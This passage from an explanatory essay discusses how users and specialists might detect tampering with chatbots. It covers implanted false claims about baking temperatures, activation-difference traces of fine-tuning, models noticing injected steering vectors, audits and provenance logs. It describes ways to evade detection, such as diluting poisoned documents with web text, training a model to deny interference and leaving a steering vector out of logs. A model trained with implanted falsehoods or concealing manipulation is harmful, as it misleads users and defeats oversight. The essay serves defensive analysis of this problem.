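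Shared ancestry is a reason to expect two models' errors to overlap heavily. Two apps may run the same model under different names, or one company may have trained its model on another's answers. Even models with no such connection learn from much of the same public text. But Reynolds points out that a separately built checker can also repeat a model's errors, while a copy of the model that has better information may avoid them. He proposes comparing a related checker with an unrelated one of equal accuracy, but doesn't report running this comparison.

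How much a second opinion protects Ana also depends on where the tampering happened. Changes made to one company's model after its release should not affect a rival's model, but falsehoods on web pages that both companies collect could affect both. Disagreement is useful even between closely related models, because it shows that at least one is wrong.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Specialists with access to a model's weights can look for tampering without knowing which question would reveal it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested a way to find out what someone had fine-tuned a model on. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations in a middle layer from the fine-tuned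 model's and averaged the differences across the texts.

They read the resulting vectors in two ways. First, they translated the vectors into words, which included "culinary" for a small model trained on the false baking documents. Second, they steered the fine-tuned model with its own difference vector, which exaggerated whatever the training had changed. When they asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began describing a method for baking cakes.

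The researchers tried this on 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false claims from synthetic documents. The others included models with emergent misalignment and one that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. An AI agent running on GPT-5 tried to work out the purpose of the training. With the vectors' readings and five chances to question the models, it identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the fine-tuned models. Without the readings, it did so for 39%, even with 50 chances. It gave a detailed and largely correct description for 30% with the readings and 1% without them.

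From these numbers, questioning a chatbot seems to be a poor way to discover what someone trained it on. The method also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with its base model, even though the fine-tuned model had also been through the developer's own chat training. Ordinary chat training alone left little or no trace, probably because it covers so many subjects.

The traces seem to arise because every training document is about the same thing, so mixing in unrelated text weakens them. For some small models, the researchers combined 40,000 false documents with varying amounts of ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 web texts reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad purpose. The mixture also weakened the false claims, substantially in a small Llama model but much less in the other two.

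Slocum and colleagues trained their larger model on the same equal mixture, and the training still implanted their false claims. Someone checking that model in this way might find nothing, and the same problem could arise with Ana's fourth chatbot.

Finding a trace of training also wouldn't show whether a chatbot's answers about ovens are correct. In the cake example, the agent correctly reported training on technical baking instructions, but its description doesn't show whether those instructions were right. The fifth chatbot learned from accurate baking documents, and its training could leave a similar trace. Specialists can therefore use a trace to choose which answers to test. None of the 33 models was used to test whether a hidden trigger could be found, and inspecting the weights would miss a steering vector that separate software adds while the model runs.

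### Whether a model notices steering

Some researchers have asked whether the model itself can detect such a vector. In the original experiment, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations. He then injected a vector for a random word on some trials and asked whether they noticed anything. To succeed, a model had to report the injection before the word had appeared in its answer, and then name the concept.

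Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 usually missed weak injections, and very strong ones made its answers incoherent. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

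The prompt also affected the results. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. An ordinary user wouldn't know to explain the experiment first.

Other groups have since repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports tests of 821 concepts on a Qwen and a Llama model. The models gave no false alarms in sets of 30 and 50 control trials, but they often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which reviews work by at least five groups, also reports that models detect that something has happened far more reliably than they identify what it was.

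*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives detection rates for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The chat model detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength, with no false alarms. Removing an activation direction associated with refusing requests raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. The base model's outputs reported a detection about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection, so they were no help in telling whether one had occurred. In another family of models, the ability to detect injections first appeared after preference training.

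These rates make an alarm much more informative than silence. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody is steering a model.

| Model | Chance of steering after the model reports it | Chance of steering after the model reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 chat model | Close to 100% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 with the refusal direction removed | 69% | 9% |

The first figure is approximate because a few control trials can't rule out false alarms. The absence of an alarm from the ordinary chat model hardly changes the odds, since that model usually gives none even when one is warranted.

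Researchers disagree about what it means when a model correctly reports an injected concept. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt pushed a model toward a concept without any injection. Four models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anything unusual, without monitoring their internal states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change can still count as introspection if the report depends on the change in the right way.

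For Ana, how often the alarm is wrong matters more than whether this is introspection, because an alarm can be reliable without introspection. But if unusual prompts can also set it off, false-alarm rates from trials with ordinary prompts understate the rate in real use.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections made small models more likely to answer yes to almost any question, including whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. A small model's "yes, I detect it" may therefore be a side effect of the injection. A more sensitive test may need to examine the model's internal activity rather than its answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in the middle layers of a Qwen model that faded before the final layers produced the output. A specialist might thus see evidence of an injection even when the model answers that there was none.

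Detection also varies with what researchers inject. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that models did not report injected pain states, although a Llama model detected something in one condition. Most of the other experiments used vectors for words such as "bread" or "justice", so they don't establish how often a model would detect a push toward 350 °F.

Even a model that notices steering might not correct its answer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* cites research showing that training can teach a model to detect steering, but that detecting it is separate from resisting it. A steered chatbot could report the steering vector and still recommend 350 °F for meringues. This check also depends on the model itself, so whoever controls the model could train it to deny any interference. Nothing in these experiments would detect false documents that somebody had trained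 into the weights.

### Inherited accuracy and live correction

Theorists have also shown that, on standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors would escape any feasible amount of testing. But Ana can make sure that something outside her chatbot would expose a wrong answer, so she doesn't have to prove that the chatbot is free of backdoors.

Reynolds distinguishes two ways the facts can influence a model's output. A model may inherit accuracy from its training because people had already corrected the texts it learned from, which he calls derivative answerability. An answer has live answerability if a new discrepancy between it and the facts can still affect it through a current route, such as a search, a measurement or a human reviewer. He calls the model and all such routes together an "arrangement", so the same model can belong to a well-corrected arrangement in one app and a poorly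 corrected one in another.

Suppose Ana's chatbot answers from its weights alone. The unaltered version learned from recipes that cooks had corrected, which may be enough to support trust in its answer, since cakes need the same temperature this year as last year. The fine-tuned version learned 450 °F from documents that nobody had corrected against real cakes. Reynolds makes a similar point about propaganda, which its writers may have revised to persuade readers rather than to fit the facts. Bakers still know the right temperature, but the chatbot's error can't be detected without an outside source.

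Now suppose the chatbot searches the web and shows Ana a recipe she can open and read. Whether this could correct a wrong answer depends on five conditions, which Reynolds groups under the name "corrective control":

1. Information about the facts has to reach the arrangement. Here the recipe must come from someone who has baked the cake.
2. Something has to be able to register a mismatch, which Ana can do by comparing the recipe with the answer.
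3. The check must not simply repeat the original error. It would if the recipe came from the false documents.
4. The mismatch has to be specific enough to act on. "350 °F" against "450 °F" is as specific as Ana could want.
5. Someone or something has to be able to act on it in time, by changing the answer or rejecting it before the cake goes in the oven.

The fine-tuned chatbot might fail the last condition by itself, since a model can keep repeating implanted claims after someone contradicts them. Ana's ability to read the source therefore matters. On Reynolds's account, she is part of the arrangement as long as she can still reject the answer, so she can make the correction even if the chatbot keeps recommending 450 °F.

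A citation alone wouldn't do this. If the chatbot names a cookbook it hasn't consulted, Reynolds calls the citation decorative, because the book had no influence on the answer. A real search can also fail to support the answer if it returns an outdated copy, half a passage, or a page that shares the question's wording but concerns something else. A recipe for pizza at 450 °F could seem to support the wrong cake temperature, and Ana would notice only if she opened it.

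A correction may not last, either. If Ana pastes the recipe into the chat and the chatbot accepts 350 °F, the next user will still get 450 °F unless the system saves and reuses the correction or somebody retrains the model.

The distinction also helps a little with the generality problem. Reynolds suggests that the routes behind an answer give reliabilists a principled way to describe the process that produced it. Answering from the weights and answering from a readable recipe would then be different processes, each with its own success rate, even in the same chatbot. Routes wouldn't separate answers to questions that contain a backdoor's trigger from answers to other questions, because both could use the same ones.

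Reynolds also predicts which additions should help with which tasks. For example, search should help with medical questions that a guideline can answer, and a measuring tool with questions about a patient's current condition. He has proposed experiments but has not yet tested real systems this way, and he accepts that a simpler theory about how much relevant information a system has might predict the results equally well. The point about Ana's recipe doesn't depend on those predictions, because evidence about cakes can't correct the answer if it can't reach either the answer or the person using it.

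### Relying on other people's audits

Few users will ever compare a model's activations, and nobody has time to look up every answer. Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research observe that people already depend on scientists, journalists and other experts for most of what they know. If that dependence can be reasonable, it seems Ana could also reasonably rely on someone else's audit of her chatbot.

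An audit report is ordinary human testimony, so the dispute about whether hearers need positive reasons to trust a speaker applies to it directly. The auditors can also take responsibility for what they tell Ana, which the chatbot apparently cannot do.

Someone who relies on an audit doesn't need to understand the auditors' methods, but she needs some reason to think they would have found and reported a problem. A record of publishing unfavorable results would be one. If an auditor passes every model it examines, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it provides no evidence that a model is trustworthy. Marchal and colleagues propose that AI systems should show competence, be open to falsification and behave in epistemically virtuous ways. The first two are reasonable to ask of auditors too.

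The audit also has to cover the model that answers Ana. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of chatbots have been tampered with, and that an audit catches 90% of these and always passes clean ones. A pass lowers the chance of tampering to about 0.5%. But if there is a 20% chance that a different, unaudited version answers Ana, and 5% of those versions have been tampered with too, her overall risk is about 1.4%. Most of that risk comes from the chance that she is using an unaudited version, so knowing which model she is using would help her more than an even more thorough audit.

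Auditors can lack independence too. A company that audits its own chatbot can see more than an outsider but has a reason to overlook embarrassing results. Auditors may also use AI systems. Minder and colleagues, for example, had one model investigate the fine-tuned models and another grade its conclusions. Marchal and colleagues worry that human review of AI could become obsolete. If related models then did most of the auditing, they might miss the same faults, so a second clean report could add little evidence to the first.

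### What provenance records would have to show

Marchal and colleagues also call for technical provenance systems, which would record where information came from. A useful record for Ana's chatbots would have to cover more than the training data, because each kind of tampering affects a different part of the system.

| What the record would have to show | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Which documents the developer and any later fine-tuner used, and who supplied them | False baking documents and some poisoned data |
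| A digital fingerprint of the weights, taken at the audit and again on the server while the model runs | Later fine-tuning or changes to the weights in memory |
| All software that changes activations during an answer | A steering vector |
| The system prompt and any pages the chatbot retrieved | Hidden instructions and poor sources |

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. With a well-designed method, any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. If the fingerprints match, the weights are the ones the auditors examined, but they could still contain a backdoor that the auditors missed.

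An engineer who can secretly add a steering vector may also be able to leave it out of the log, so someone the engineer doesn't control should keep or verify the log. Ana would probably never read it, but it could still help her if specialists read it and had a way to warn her.

Even a complete and honest record shows only how an answer came about. It could show that someone trained the fourth chatbot on 40,000 documents about baking, and who supplied them, without showing whether 450 °F is right. Checking that would require comparing the documents with a reliable cookbook or baking a cake at that temperature.
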